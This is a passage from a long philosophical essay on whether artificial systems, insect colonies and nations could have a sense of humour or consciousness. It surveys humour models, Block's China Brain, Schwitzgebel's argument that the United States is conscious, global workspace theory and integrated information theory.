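Suslov's *Computer Model of a "Sense of Humour". I. General Algorithm* (2007) also treats humour as the correction of a mistake, but explains why the mistake happens. In his model, the brain gives each word several possible meanings and follows the most likely combinations at the same time. It can't wait for certainty, because someone unsure whether a shape is a bear or a bush needs an answer soon. When time runs out, the brain sends the most likely reading to consciousness and keeps the rivals in working memory. If a rival later becomes more likely, the brain has to quickly delete the first reading and replace it, and Suslov identifies humour with this malfunction.

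In one of his examples, a man says that his uncle has a new cedar chest, and his friend replies that the uncle only had a wooden leg last time. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 90% chance that "chest" means a box and a 10% chance that it means a part of the body. If the reply is 50 times more likely under the second reading, the probability of that reading rises to about 85%, and the listener has to abandon the first.

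The model gives a simple account of comic timing. If the joke goes too fast, the wrong reading never reaches consciousness. If it goes too slowly, the right reading has already dropped out of working memory, and the listener has nothing to switch to. A familiar joke fails because the listener already knows that the wrong reading is wrong and doesn't accept it.

Suslov does not think pleasure is essential to humour. He compares humour to sneezing and coughing, which clear the airways whether or not anyone enjoys them. His model mentions consciousness, but a functional version could replace it with whatever part of the system acts on the chosen reading.

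A definition that counts every corrected wrong prediction as amusement is far too broad. Many computer processors predict which instructions they will need next and start on them early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the work and go back. A laptop does this constantly, so under this definition it would count as amused thousands of times within a few seconds.

### Saving bits

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, makes the reward central. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines a learner that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. When it finds a better model, its reward is:

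reward = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

Both models have to encode the same data. Otherwise the learner could earn a reward by moving to a dark room, where there is very little to encode.

Schmidhuber (2010) applies this to a joke about the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader expects a fourth F, so the last word takes many bits to encode. The reader then sees how it fits, presumably because a ruder word would have completed the list. With invented figures, the saving might look like this:

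| What the model encodes | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The first three words | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| "Mating" | 14 bits | 5 bits |
| The rule that a speaker may avoid a rude word | 0 | 3 bits |
| Total | 20 bits | 14 bits |

The reward is 6 bits. If the list had ended with "seventeen", the last word would have been just as unexpected, but no better model would have accounted for it, so the reward would have been zero.

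This account does not require laughter or a nervous system. The reward is a number, and it counts as a reward because the learner chooses actions it expects will increase that number. But the same formula also rewards scientific discoveries. Newton's law of gravity saved an enormous number of bits, so the formula would rank it among the funniest things anyone has said. Schmidhuber accepts the similarity. He thinks jokes, music and science all offer the same kind of reward, and he noticed himself grinning in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling. An earlier version of his measure is formally identical to the Bayesian surprise that Itti and Baldi used to explain attention. His account describes curiosity or fun in general better than it describes humour.

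### Removing the human parts

Laughter is the easiest part of human humour to leave out of a definition. In Hurley and colleagues' theory, laughter is a public signal of the skill underlying mirth, according to a review by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong quoted in *Why we laugh* (Bownds, 2011). People can find a joke funny without laughing, especially when they read it alone. They also laugh when there is no joke, and the psychologist Robert Provine recorded students laughing at ordinary remarks such as "I'll see you guys later".

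The definition can also leave out the presence of other people, which seems to affect how much people laugh more than whether they understand the joke. Human taste is harder to leave out. Suslov asks whether a program could "laugh" in the same cases as a person, and thinks it could for simple plays on words. But a program might fail that test because it didn't know about wooden legs, and the failure would then show a gap in its knowledge rather than in its sense of humour.

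The psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren developed the benign-violation theory, which holds that something is funny when it seems wrong or threatening but also harmless. This explains slapstick and dirty jokes more easily than an account based on false beliefs does, but less of the theory remains once human ideas of what is wrong are removed. It then requires only that a system register something as both a violation of a norm and harmless. A virus scanner that flags a file as suspicious and then clears it comes close to doing that.

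Each of the other theories is more useful. Suslov explains why a system would commit to an interpretation too early, Hurley and colleagues require that the mistake was unexamined and does little harm, and Schmidhuber shows how a reward could work without a human body.

### The Brain hears an echo

An imaginary case shows how these pieces fit together. A Matrioshka Brain picks up radio pulses from nearby space. It may have to prepare for a visitor, so it can't wait for certainty. It never examines its assumption that the pulses came from somebody else, and it settles on the most likely explanation, that another machine is approaching. It then turns some of its telescopes towards the source.

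Guaspari complains that "covert" entry and "commitment" remain metaphors in the book, and one of its examples shows the difficulty. A woman forgets to stop at a cash machine on her way to a shop. In one version, a friend asks where the nearest machine is, and this reminds her. In another, she searches for the receipt to check her balance, can't find it, and realises she never went. Hurley and colleagues think only the second version is funny, because the search committed her to the false belief that she had been to the machine. Greengross and Mankoff can't see why the first version wouldn't involve the same belief, and they doubt that the second is funny.

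Both terms can be defined more exactly for a machine. An assumption enters covertly if the system uses it without listing it as something to check. The system commits to an interpretation by acting on it, as the woman does when she looks for a receipt and the Brain does when it turns its telescopes.

A check then shows that this interpretation was wrong. The pulses match, one for one, those that the Brain sent out an hour earlier. They have bounced off a comet about 540 million km away, and the Brain has mistaken its own signal for a stranger's. It has lost only a little telescope time.

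So far the Brain has only registered an error. For this to count as humour, finding the mistake must also raise some quantity that the Brain's choices tend to increase, so that it looks for more mistakes of the same kind when it has spare capacity. One possible definition is therefore that a system has humour if it acts on an interpretation it has not checked, a check then overturns that interpretation with little loss to the system, and the system seeks out such reversals.

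Under this definition, the Brain can have humour even if it finds different things funny from people. For example, its favourite reversals might concern the orbits of dust grains and take a century to set up.

### Whose mistake?

The Brain has to make the mistake as a whole. If one shell believes in the visitor, another suspects an echo and a third hasn't heard about the pulses yet, the Brain has no single commitment to overturn, and the discovery overturns a belief in one part while confirming one in another.

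Five hundred people in a theatre may fall for the same joke at the same moment, but each person makes and corrects their own mistake. They probably laugh more because they are together, though that doesn't mean the audience itself got the joke.

As with perception, an action can sometimes give a system the unity that its parts' separate states lack. A flying honeybee swarm can head for only one site, even if some of its scouts preferred another. If the swarm turned back because returning scouts had found the site flooded, this would reverse something the swarm was doing that no bee could do alone. But to have humour, the swarm would also have to seek out such reversals. Wasted flights use up energy, and it is hard to see what a swarm would gain from seeking them out.

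### Does the reward have to be pleasure?

Without the reward, ordinary error correction would qualify as humour. A network that detects a corrupted message and requests it again has overturned a reading with little loss, and networks do this routinely. Engineers can schedule such checks, so no reward is needed to make them happen. Dennett's argument for mirth therefore applies only to systems in which checking competes with other activities for resources. A brain is such a system, and a Matrioshka Brain might be too if its designers let it decide how to use its time.

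Even a reward may not be enough for humour. Suppose a bank pays bonuses to staff who find hidden errors in its forecasts. The bank acts on unexamined assumptions, overturns them before they do harm and seeks out more. It meets the candidate definition, but it seems strange to say that the bank is amused.

The bank wants corrections because errors cost money. People also enjoy jokes that correct no important error, and will pay a comedian to mislead them. So the definition could require the system to seek reversals for their own sake. Experimenters could test this by offering a system two archives that improve its models equally. One would present its contents plainly, while the other would first lead the system into a harmless misreading. A learner driven only by Schmidhuber's reward should have no preference if both archives saved the same number of bits using the same resources. A system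 that kept choosing the misleading archive would meet the requirement.

This still might not be humour. A person who loved trick questions would also choose the misleading archive, and might never find any of it funny. Greengross and Mankoff point out that a misleading crossword clue, such as "Pop star" for "nova", produces an "aha" and not a "ha-ha". If the definition excludes laughter, the difference between these reactions may lie in how they feel, and whether a whole system can feel anything is a separate question.

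## Consciousness judged by function and behaviour

A machine could seek out its own harmless mistakes for their own sake and feel nothing when it found one. The question of phenomenal consciousness is whether there is anything it is like to be such a machine, or a colony or a nation. Many philosophers and scientists would answer it by looking at what a system does and how its parts work together. This test suits large distributed systems because it doesn't require a skull or a single body. Critics reply that it would count far too many things as conscious, and their most famous example is a nation.

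### A nation that runs a mind

In *The China Brain*, an extract from *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) imagines a body like a human's but with a hollow head. Inside, lights show what the senses detect, buttons work the muscles, and a card on the wall shows a letter. The head is full of little men, each with one simple job. One waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and swaps the card for an M. Together, the men carry out a complete machine table for a particular person, so the body does whatever that person would do.

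Block then gives the little men's jobs to the people of China, who number about a billion. They communicate with the body and one another by two-way radio, and satellites display the letter. For an hour, the country has the same functional organisation as the person. In Block's version each citizen carries out one entry in the table, though people often retell the story with each citizen acting as a neuron.

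If functionalism is true, this system has the person's mental states, including any pain. Block thinks it is at least seriously doubtful that the system feels anything, and that functionalists should give a reason to accept a doctrine with such a strange result. He calls this the absent qualia argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way pain hurts.

One reply is that brains don't seem likely to have feelings either. Block agrees that no physical mechanism does. But people know that they have both brains and feelings, so they can dismiss the doubt about brains. They know nothing comparable about the nation. Block is more dismissive of the objection that the nation would think too slowly. We might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films, and who might have to slow down films of us to follow ours.

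*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses a challenge from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who argued that implementing a mind's machine table would take at least 10^30,000,000 little men. Machine tables grow so quickly because they need an entry for every combination of state and input, and just thirty on-or-off inputs have about a billion combinations. Using one person per neuron would take far fewer people, but the brain has about 100 billion neurons, more than ten times the number of people alive. Intuitions about crowds this large may be unreliable.

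The story is also a poor guide to real nations, which don't copy the organisation of a human mind. Block points out that his system would scream and wince because somebody designed it to mimic a person, so pain would not be the best explanation of the screams. Nobody designed the United States that way, so if it behaves like a conscious being, its behaviour needs a different explanation.

### The case for the United States

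Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that a real nation may already qualify. By "the United States" he means a concrete thing with people among its parts. Its stream of experience would be additional to the experiences of its members. In outline, the argument is:

1. Materialism is true, so a being is conscious because of how its matter is organised.
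2. Rabbits are conscious.
3. Aliens that behaved much as people do would be conscious too, even with very different bodies.
4. Such aliens could have brains spread out in space, or be made of many smaller animals.
5. So a system can be conscious although it is scattered or has animals as parts. Since rabbits are conscious, it need not be very intelligent either.
6. The United States has the kinds of organisation that materialists think make brains conscious, at least to the degree that a rabbit does.
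7. So, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the middle steps with two invented species. One, the Sirian supersquid, has a brain distributed among a thousand tentacles, which exchange signals by light. The signals travel so fast that a supersquid can detach its limbs and send them across the sea with hardly any interruption to its thoughts. Each supersquid uses its own wavelength, which keeps its thoughts private when its limbs mingle with those of others. Supersquids make art and write philosophy about their experiences. Schwitzgebel thinks only a prejudice in favour of bodies in one piece, which he calls "contiguism", would lead anyone to deny that they are conscious.

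Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and converse well, though they think at roughly a tenth of human speed. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. The antheads appreciate Shakespeare's plays, although no individual insect knows anything about him.

To extend the argument to rabbit-level intelligence, Schwitzgebel adds the squidbit, a less intelligent relative of the supersquid. Over time, the squidbit's limbs become more independent, until its central body does little except produce new limbs and Earth's entomologists call that body a queen. He asks at what point the individual would have become a group.

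The United States is supposed to meet the materialist's criteria as follows:

| Criterion | Schwitzgebel's evidence |
|---|---|
| Massive exchange of information | People constantly see, hear and message one another |
| Flexible pursuit of goals | The country expanded west, and its army goes round a mountain instead of crashing into it |
| Self-monitoring | The Census Bureau counts the population, and the Pentagon monitors the army and itself |
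| Communication with its own kind | It threatens, fights and makes peace with other nations |
| A history that gives its states meaning | It has long interacted with its surroundings and other nations |

He compares the exchange of information in a brain and in the country by counting connections. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 in total. The country has about 3 × 10^8 people, each with about 10^8 light-sensitive cells per eye. If one in 300 of these cells is responding to something people have made or done, the country also has 10^14 connections.

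This figure counts much of the same information repeatedly. If a million people watch one broadcast at a megabit per second, a trillion bits reach them every second, but only a million of those bits are distinct. Schwitzgebel notes that an enormous computer download would presumably not be conscious, so his argument depends mostly on how the information is organised, not on its quantity alone.

### Where the argument is weakest

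The step from clever aliens to rabbits mixes two reasons for believing that something is conscious. Schwitzgebel credits rabbits with consciousness because their biology is so much like ours, and supersquids because they behave like us, even discussing their own experiences. A squidbit's kinship with supersquids is a reason to think it conscious, just as a rabbit's kinship with people is. The United States has no such relatives. Schwitzgebel could answer that rabbits, squidbits and nations share the organisation that matters, but he describes it only in general terms, and a rabbit may have some more specific feature that a nation lacks.

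The philosopher David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the country's complex abilities may come mostly from its members and only slightly from the relations between them. Similarly, someone could accept that an anthead run by ten million insects has a mind of its own, but reasonably deny that an anthead run by two intelligent creatures who sit in its hump and talk has one.

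Schwitzgebel replies that two creatures exchange little information, while 300 million people exchange a great deal. He adds that animals also rely heavily on subsystems. A rabbit's visual system, for example, may detect a snake largely by itself and pass the result to the rest of the brain. This shows that relying on capable parts doesn't rule out consciousness, but not that the country has any further ability that consciousness could accompany. If analysts find a hidden enemy and officials read their report, the people involved have already done all the perceiving.

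Fred Dretske objected that a nation's representations depend on the conscious states of others. A column of mercury doesn't become conscious when people call it a thermometer. But the people who give a nation's representations their meaning are parts of the nation, not outside users, just as the insects in an anthead are parts of the anthead.

Andy Clark has objected that consciousness requires fast, synchronised exchanges of a kind that take place inside the brain, which a country can't support. A planet-sized alien whose signals took hours to arrive couldn't support them either, and Schwitzgebel sees no principled reason to deny that it would be conscious if it acted like us. Daniel Dennett objected more modestly that calling a nation conscious would mislead people into imagining something too human. Schwitzgebel accepts that a nation's anger would involve no rush of blood to the head,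 and he doesn't claim to know what it is like for a nation to enforce an embargo.

### Conscious parts in a conscious whole

A simpler way to exclude nations is to deny that conscious beings can have conscious parts. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam identifies being in pain with a functional state of the whole organism. He adds the condition that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation needed for pain. He includes this condition to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain.

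Putnam gives no other reason for the condition, and Block noticed that it has an odd consequence. Suppose tiny conscious creatures entered someone's brain and each took over the work of a neuron or part of one. The person would go on talking about their experiences as before, but under Putnam's condition they would no longer have experiences. Integrated information theory contains a related condition, with its own justification.

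François Kammerer, who helped develop the liberal definition of introspection, has proposed a narrower principle, which Schwitzgebel (2016) quotes and answers in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* Under this principle, a whole does not have a particular conscious state if two conditions hold. First, some part has a role that it can perform only by consciously representing the whole, for example by having beliefs about what the whole should do. Second, if no part performed such a role, the whole would lose the organisation that normally gives a system that state.

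This fits the case of a car and its driver. The pair steers round obstacles only because the driver thinks about where the car should go, so there is no need to credit the pair with a mind as well. Antheads can still be conscious, because their insects have no thoughts about the mammoth, and so can the person whose neurons are tiny creatures. Presumably the principle doesn't exclude real ant colonies either, since ants do their work without beliefs about the colony. It does count against consciousness in firms and governments, because their members often have to ask what the organisation wants.

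Schwitzgebel first replies that the principle leaves room for other conscious groups of people, which is what he mainly wants to establish. It might not even rule out the United States itself. The United States he has in mind is roughly the residents and their artefacts, without the land or the unharvested crops. Someone who thinks about "the United States" may be thinking of the government or the territory, and so may not be representing the thing that is supposed to be conscious.

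He also argues that the principle makes a group's consciousness depend on its members' motives. In his example, Leo processes video from one part of an ocean trench for a conscious group that he at first knows nothing about. On Tuesday he learns about the group and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he feels obliged to the group. His thoughts about the group now seem necessary for his work, so under the principle the group should lose its visual experience of the trench. On Thursday he cheers up and the experience should return, even though the video processing has been the same all week.

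Kammerer could say that Leo's thoughts were never really required, since Leo managed without them on Monday. But the principle excludes fewer groups if "required" is read this strictly. Kammerer's own theory allows that an unconscious system could perform the same complex role as a person, and if so, no role strictly requires conscious thoughts.

Finally, Schwitzgebel doubts that the principle has any motivation apart from excluding groups. Kammerer defends it on grounds of simplicity, arguing that we shouldn't add a conscious group if its members' mental states explain what it does. But the same reasoning would threaten human consciousness, because cells or molecules could in principle explain what people do, and restricting it to groups looks ad hoc. Explaining a group's behaviour through its members also isn't always simpler. For example, an army landed at a certain beach because the beach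 offered the clearest path to the capital, and an account of every private's motives would be far longer.

This last reply is a good answer to the claim that group-level explanations are redundant. But goals and information about the coast are enough to explain the landing, even if the army felt nothing.

### Does it take living tissue?

Some philosophers think that consciousness depends on biology and that no arrangement of signals is enough to produce it. John Searle held that beer cans, wire and windmills could never have experiences, however they were arranged, because a conscious system would need the causal powers of a brain. He allowed that other materials might have those powers, but did not say how to tell which.

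Requiring living tissue for consciousness would exclude Bradbury's computer around a star but not an ant colony. It also would not exclude the United States, which Schwitzgebel estimates contains about 3 × 10^19 neurons. Excluding the United States would mean requiring that the neurons connect with one another in the right way, as they do inside a single head, and explaining what is special about those connections. If common sense is the reason for denying that a system of beer cans could be conscious, it is also a reason to accept that a talking Martian without neurons could be.

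More specific biological proposals have been hard to reconcile even with evidence from people. One linked consciousness to neurons firing in synchrony about 40 times a second. But people lose consciousness during some seizures in which brain activity is intense and synchronised.

### Awareness without experience

List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, argues tentatively that organised groups can be agents without being phenomenally conscious. List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, has other states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Firms, courts and countries can meet this definition, but shoppers who happen to be in the same supermarket do not.

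List separates awareness, which has a functional definition, from experience. He thinks groups are literally aware of things, as when the FBI is aware of some facts in an investigation but not others. He also says his university has a version of sleep. During the holidays it shuts its offices and sends automatic replies, but it becomes active again if the press uncovers a scandal.

To get from awareness to experience, a theorist needs what List calls a bridge principle, which states the functional or physical conditions under which a system is phenomenally conscious. The verdict on groups depends on which one is true:

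| A system is conscious if it has | Verdict on groups | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agency or cognition | Conscious | Thermostats may qualify |
| Agency or cognition above a set complexity | Some may be conscious | The cut-off seems arbitrary |
| Representations of its own mental states | Conscious if suitably organised | Many animals may not qualify |
| A living brain like a mammal's | Not conscious | It ignores other biologies, and doesn't separate waking from coma |
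| Any information processing | Conscious | Nearly everything qualifies |
| A global workspace | Conscious if suitably organised | It may explain only awareness |

List asks that a principle classify the clear cases correctly, counting dogs as conscious and combustion engines as not conscious, without special pleading. His own argument against group consciousness uses integrated information theory. Of the functional principles, the global workspace has the most experimental support, and it is easy to imagine in a group.

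### One message for everybody

Global workspace theory holds that a mind contains many specialised processes that work largely in isolation. *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), which argues that it does not, gives the example of a process that turns sound into recognisable speech. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) describes a workspace that integrates information from perception, emotion and memory, and broadcasts the result back to those systems and on to others, such as those for speech, planning and decision-making. According to the theory, a representation becomes conscious when it enters this broadcast.

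Suppose smoke reaches a woman's nose while she is talking on the phone. If only her smell system processes it, the smoke might affect her mood without her knowing why. If the smell enters the workspace, she can mention it, remember the pan on the stove and decide to hang up.

Psychologists test the theory with techniques that keep a stimulus out of consciousness. In backward masking, for example, a second image follows the first so quickly that the viewer doesn't notice the first. Researchers then compare people's brain activity when they report seeing an image with their activity when they don't. The method depends on the assumption that healthy adults can report their experiences accurately.

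A siren also sends one message to everyone in a town, and a network of computers can keep its clocks in agreement by passing the time around. *The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post about the philosopher Henry Shevlin's work, mentions this network as an extremely simple case of global sharing and says most people dismiss the idea that it is conscious. Neither the siren's message nor the network's combines information from different specialists or is selected over rival messages. The same is true of the calming pheromone that may spread through a raider ant nest.

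A firm comes closer. Its sales, engineering and finance departments work mostly apart, and each brings problems to a weekly meeting that has time for only a few. At the meeting, they combine what they know about a late delivery and email their conclusion to everyone. Sales then warns the customers, finance changes the budget, and engineering reports something new the following week. The firm has specialised parts, limited capacity, integration and a broadcast that many different systems use.

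If workspace theory requires only that information be broadcast to many receiving systems, many firms are conscious, at least of things like late deliveries. A defender could add that the broadcast must be fast, or that the receiving systems must be more like a person's, but neither restriction follows from the idea of a workspace. Chalmers has also objected that the theory doesn't explain why information in a workspace should be experienced and not just widely available. The firm is aware in List's sense, but it may not experience anything.

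### How much of a human being is required?

Most theories of consciousness describe mechanisms found in people, and no other system is likely to have exactly the same ones. A theorist applying such a theory to another system has to decide how much detail to keep. Shevlin (2021), in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*, calls this the specificity problem. If the theorist keeps too little detail, a few connected neurons or clocks might qualify as conscious, but if they keep too much, only people will.

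Birch asks what would happen if a person's global workspace lost, one by one, the systems that receive its broadcasts. A person who lost only speech would presumably still be conscious. It is harder to say whether someone who also lost the ability to think about other minds would be. The theory doesn't specify which losses matter, because the evidence for it comes from people who have all of these systems.

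Conservative theorists would require most or all of the human features for consciousness, which rules out the firm but also most animals. Liberals would accept anything with the general pattern, including the firm and probably the clocks. Incrementalists would say the firm is conscious to a small degree, which conflicts with the common feeling that a thing either has experiences or doesn't.

Peter Carruthers rejects the question of whether other animals are conscious, for reasons given in the blog post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*. In people, a signal either sets off a broadcast across the brain or it doesn't, so there is a sharp line. Other species only have systems that are more or less similar to the human ones that receive the broadcast. There may therefore be no fact about whether a given animal is conscious, just as there may be no definite number of minds in a partly merged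 group of robots. Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, accuses Carruthers of a double standard, because Carruthers treats the intuition that consciousness has no degrees as safe from future science but expects science to overturn the intuition that there is always a fact about who is conscious.

One can also divide confidence among several versions of the theory. Suppose someone assumes that workspace theory is right, and gives a 60% chance to a strict version that requires the full human set, 30% to a middle version that requires memory and planning, and 10% to a loose version that requires only system-wide sharing. The clocks satisfy only the loose version, so they have a 10% chance of being conscious. A firm with records and plans also satisfies the middle version, so its chance is 40%. If the person is only 20% confident in workspace theory itself, the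 theory contributes 8 percentage points to the firm's chance, and other theories may add to that.

This lets an investigator say something about firms before anyone has solved the specificity problem. But the percentages here are invented, and it isn't obvious how to find better ones. Healthy adults satisfy all three versions, so studying them doesn't favour any one. Studying people with brain injuries could help, because if someone who couldn't plan still gave convincing reports of experience, the middle version would become less likely. However, no injury would leave a person with the organisation of a firm.

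### Looking for a cluster of abilities

Birch calls the problem a dilemma of demandingness. Conditions that closely match the human brain are well supported by evidence, but we can learn little from them about other systems. Weaker conditions apply more widely, but there is poor evidence that meeting them is enough for consciousness. Judging by behaviour without a theory doesn't solve the problem either. People often learn to avoid things because they hurt, but rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain show similar avoidance behaviour.

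His "theory-light" approach makes one assumption, that consciously perceiving something makes a cluster of mental abilities easier to use. Researchers identify the cluster in people and then look for it in other species. Birch has three candidates:

- **Learning across a gap.** People heard a tone and felt a puff of air at the eye a second later. They learned to blink at the right time only if they were aware of the connection. Some experiments found that unaware people could still learn when the tone and the puff overlapped, though others dispute this.
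- **Adapting quickly to a reversal.** Arrowheads on a screen predicted where a target would appear. When the experimenters reversed the relationship, people who had consciously seen the arrowheads adapted within 100 trials. People who had seen them only unconsciously did not.
- **Linking different senses.** People may find it easier to associate a sight with a sound when they are conscious of both, but the evidence is inconclusive.

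Finding one of these abilities in an animal would prove little, because a sceptic could say that the animal does unconsciously what people do consciously. Birch proposes trying masking on the animal too. If the same mask disabled the whole cluster but left simpler learning intact, that would be evidence that the abilities belong together and that the mask was working. Bees adapt quickly to reversals, and bumblebees that had learned a cross-shaped pattern of scent preferred a cross-shaped pattern they could see. Nobody had tried masking these abilities in bees when Birch wrote, and he took no position on whether bees are conscious.

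A colony is harder to test, because its members may already have the abilities. If a bee colony switches quickly from blue flowers to yellow ones, each forager may simply have learned the reversal. A country would pass every test on the list because its citizens would. To test the whole, an experimenter has to design a test that no member can pass alone. For example, the experimenter could expose ants at one entrance to a scent and, 30 seconds later, expose different ants at another entrance to heat. If the colony learned to prepare for heat after the scent, even though no ant had encountered both, the learning would depend on signals between ants.

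Masking would be harder to imitate in an ant colony. Blocking signals between ants would stop the learning, but blocking signals between the parts of any distributed system, conscious or not, would stop it from combining information. A useful mask would have to disrupt the demanding kinds of learning while leaving the colony's simpler learning intact, and it isn't clear what could do that.

### Checking the indicators

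Shevlin doubts that the markers are enough on their own to identify consciousness. Markers that accompany consciousness in people may occur without it in a very different system, and a conscious system may lack them. An engineer could also build a machine to pass the tests without the mechanism that makes passing them evidence of consciousness. In Shevlin's "modest theoretical approach", researchers use markers to find candidates and then examine how those candidates work, guided by several theories. If the lancelet, a very simple sea animal, showed some of the markers, researchers would look in its nervous system for structures that theories of consciousness predict.

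For a colony that passed the test with scent and heat, this would mean tracing how the signals travelled. If the scent only left a chemical that made ants near the other entrance more excitable, we would have little reason to suspect a workspace. But *The specificity problem* objects that the approach seems to assume consciousness needs a human-like architecture. Evolution often produces different solutions to the same problem, so a colony might have experiences without having a workspace.

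Researchers check an indicator in people against what the subjects say, which they can't do with bees. A nation can issue statements, but people who already know how to talk about feelings write them, so they are poor evidence for the same reason as the screams of Block's imaginary body. If a government announced that the nation was in pain, the best explanation would be that an official thought the statement was appropriate.

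## Consciousness judged by integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed integrated information theory since 2004. Its supporters start with properties they claim every experience has, and work out what kind of physical system could have them. They give no weight to what a system does or says, so a colony that does nothing clever could be conscious, and a machine could talk fluently about feelings it doesn't have.

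### From experience to causes

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) begins with the claim that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having an experience. It lists five properties of experience, called axioms, and turns each one into a condition on causes and effects. Its example is someone who wakes up and sees a bed in a white room.

| Every experience is | In the example | So the physical system must |
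|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | It exists for the person who wakes | Affect itself |
| Specific | The wall is white | Be in a state that picks out a particular cause and effect |
| Unitary | The left and right sides of the view belong to one experience | Lose something however someone cuts it up |
| Definite | It includes the view ahead, but not the wall behind the person's head | Have a definite border |
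| Structured | The bed is in the room | Have parts whose causes and effects overlap |

The list leaves out space, time, emotion and a sense of self, because people can conceive of experiences without them and some have had such experiences through meditation or drugs. Albantakis and colleagues move from the axioms to the conditions in the last column by what they call an inference to a good explanation, not by logical deduction.

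### Cutting a system up

Phi measures how much of a system's influence on itself would disappear if someone cut the system into parts. Take two switches, A and B. At each step, A copies B's last position and B copies A's. Both are on now, so both will certainly be on at the next step. Suppose an investigator cuts the link from B to A by replacing it with random noise. A is then on only half the time, and the probability that both are on falls from 1 to ½. The loss is:

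*φ* = *p* × log₂(*p* / *p*ᶜᵘᵗ)

Here *p* is the probability of the state that the intact system specifies, and *p*ᶜᵘᵗ is the probability of that state after the cut. Cutting one link lowers the probability from 1 to ½, a loss of 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Cutting both lowers it to ¼, a loss of 2 bits.

The calculation uses the cut that matters least, because a system is only as unified as the weakest connection between its parts. To compare large and small cuts, the investigator divides each loss by the number of connections that the cut could sever. For the two switches, the result is 1 for every cut. When cuts tie, she uses the largest loss before division, so the pair's phi is 2. She also calculates how well the present state fits its possible causes and takes the lower of the two results, which are equal here.

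If a third switch, C, copies A but nothing copies C, the phi of all three switches together is 0, because C has no outputs and cutting them makes no difference. Any system in which signals travel only one way has a phi of 0 for the same reason.

The current version of the theory also has a second quantity, capital Φ. It adds up the causes and effects of all the subsets of a system, along with their overlaps, and is meant to measure the amount of experience. "Phi" here means the first quantity, which is used to determine which systems are conscious. The 2014 version used a single number for both purposes.

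### Only the highest phi counts

Three units can form seven different sets, counting single units, and several of these sets may have some phi. Under the exclusion rule, when sets overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, two of three units together have a phi of 0.17, one of those two alone has 0.06, and all three together have 0.13, so of these sets only the pair is conscious.

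Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that without this rule we would count the same causes once for each set they belong to. They describe a network of five small clusters, each with a phi of 0.19. The clusters affect one another only weakly, so cutting the links between them loses little, and the whole network has a phi of only 0.03. Under this rule, there are therefore five tiny subjects of experience and no sixth one made up of all of them.

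Overlapping sets can have much closer phi values than that. In a six-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, four of the units have a phi of 0.15 and the full set has a slightly lower one. To an observer, all six units behave as a highly integrated whole. But under the theory the four units form a complex, which is a set with a higher phi than any set that overlaps it. The full set is therefore excluded, and the remaining two units form a separate complex with a low phi.

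### A nation, a colony and a computer around a star

Tononi and Koch apply the rule to two people in conversation. Each brain contains a complex with a high phi. The two people talking form a larger system with some phi, but much less than either brain, so each person has an experience and the pair has none of its own. Tononi and Koch likewise conclude that the more than 300 million citizens of the United States are each conscious, but the country as a whole is not. List's argument against group consciousness rests on a similar guess about how integrated groups are.

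Nobody has calculated the phi of a brain or a country, but the guess is reasonable. Schwitzgebel's estimate of the connections between Americans is weak evidence here, because phi depends on the weakest cut through the system and not on the total amount of communication. A country probably has many weak cuts, such as the one between a remote valley and everywhere else.

The exclusion rule resembles Putnam's ban on conscious parts, but it can rule out consciousness in either the whole or its parts. If a nation's phi rose above that of its citizens' brains, the nation would be conscious and the citizens would not.

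Whether a colony is conscious under this theory depends on how simple its members are. Tononi and Koch point out that a honeybee has about 800,000 nerve cells in dense feedback circuits. A swarm whose bees communicate by dancing and butting one another is probably not conscious, because it would have less integrated information than any one of its bees. A system with very simple members can more easily be conscious as a whole. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six units, each of which copies the one before it with a little noise. The ring has a phi of 1.74, and no smaller set of its units has any, because removing one unit breaks the circle. The theory therefore allows six switches in a ring to be one conscious system, though the ring would have very little experience. Its Φ is about 8, compared with 6,747 for a network of six units with richer connections.

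Under integrated information theory, whether a machine is conscious depends on its physical wiring. Albantakis and colleagues compare three circuits that could each open a tollgate after eight coins. All three go through equivalent sequences of internal states. The first has a Φ (the theory's measure of integrated information) of 21 and the second 3.6, while the third splits into two smaller complexes. Two Matrioshka Brains could likewise run the same program but have completely different experiences.

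Tononi and Koch suspect that an ordinary computer would break up into many tiny complexes, because each of its components connects directly with only a few others. A Matrioshka Brain built from such components might contain no large mind. Its slow signals would also be a problem, because the exclusion rule applies to timescales as well as to sets of units. Signals take about 17 minutes to cross a machine as wide as the Earth's orbit. To have a single mind, the whole machine would need a higher phi at that pace than any of its local circuits has when working in billionths of a second.

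### A ring of any size

Until recently, theorists had shown only small systems to be complexes, by calculating one example at a time. They did not know whether a large system could have more integrated information than any of its parts. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that it can.

Mayeux's system is a ring of on/off units. Each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of the next two units clockwise. It will be on if an odd number of the three are on now. If the ring has eight or more units and the number of units is not divisible by three, the whole ring has a phi of at least 4 and every smaller set of its units has less than 4, whichever units are on. The program Lean has checked every step of the proof.

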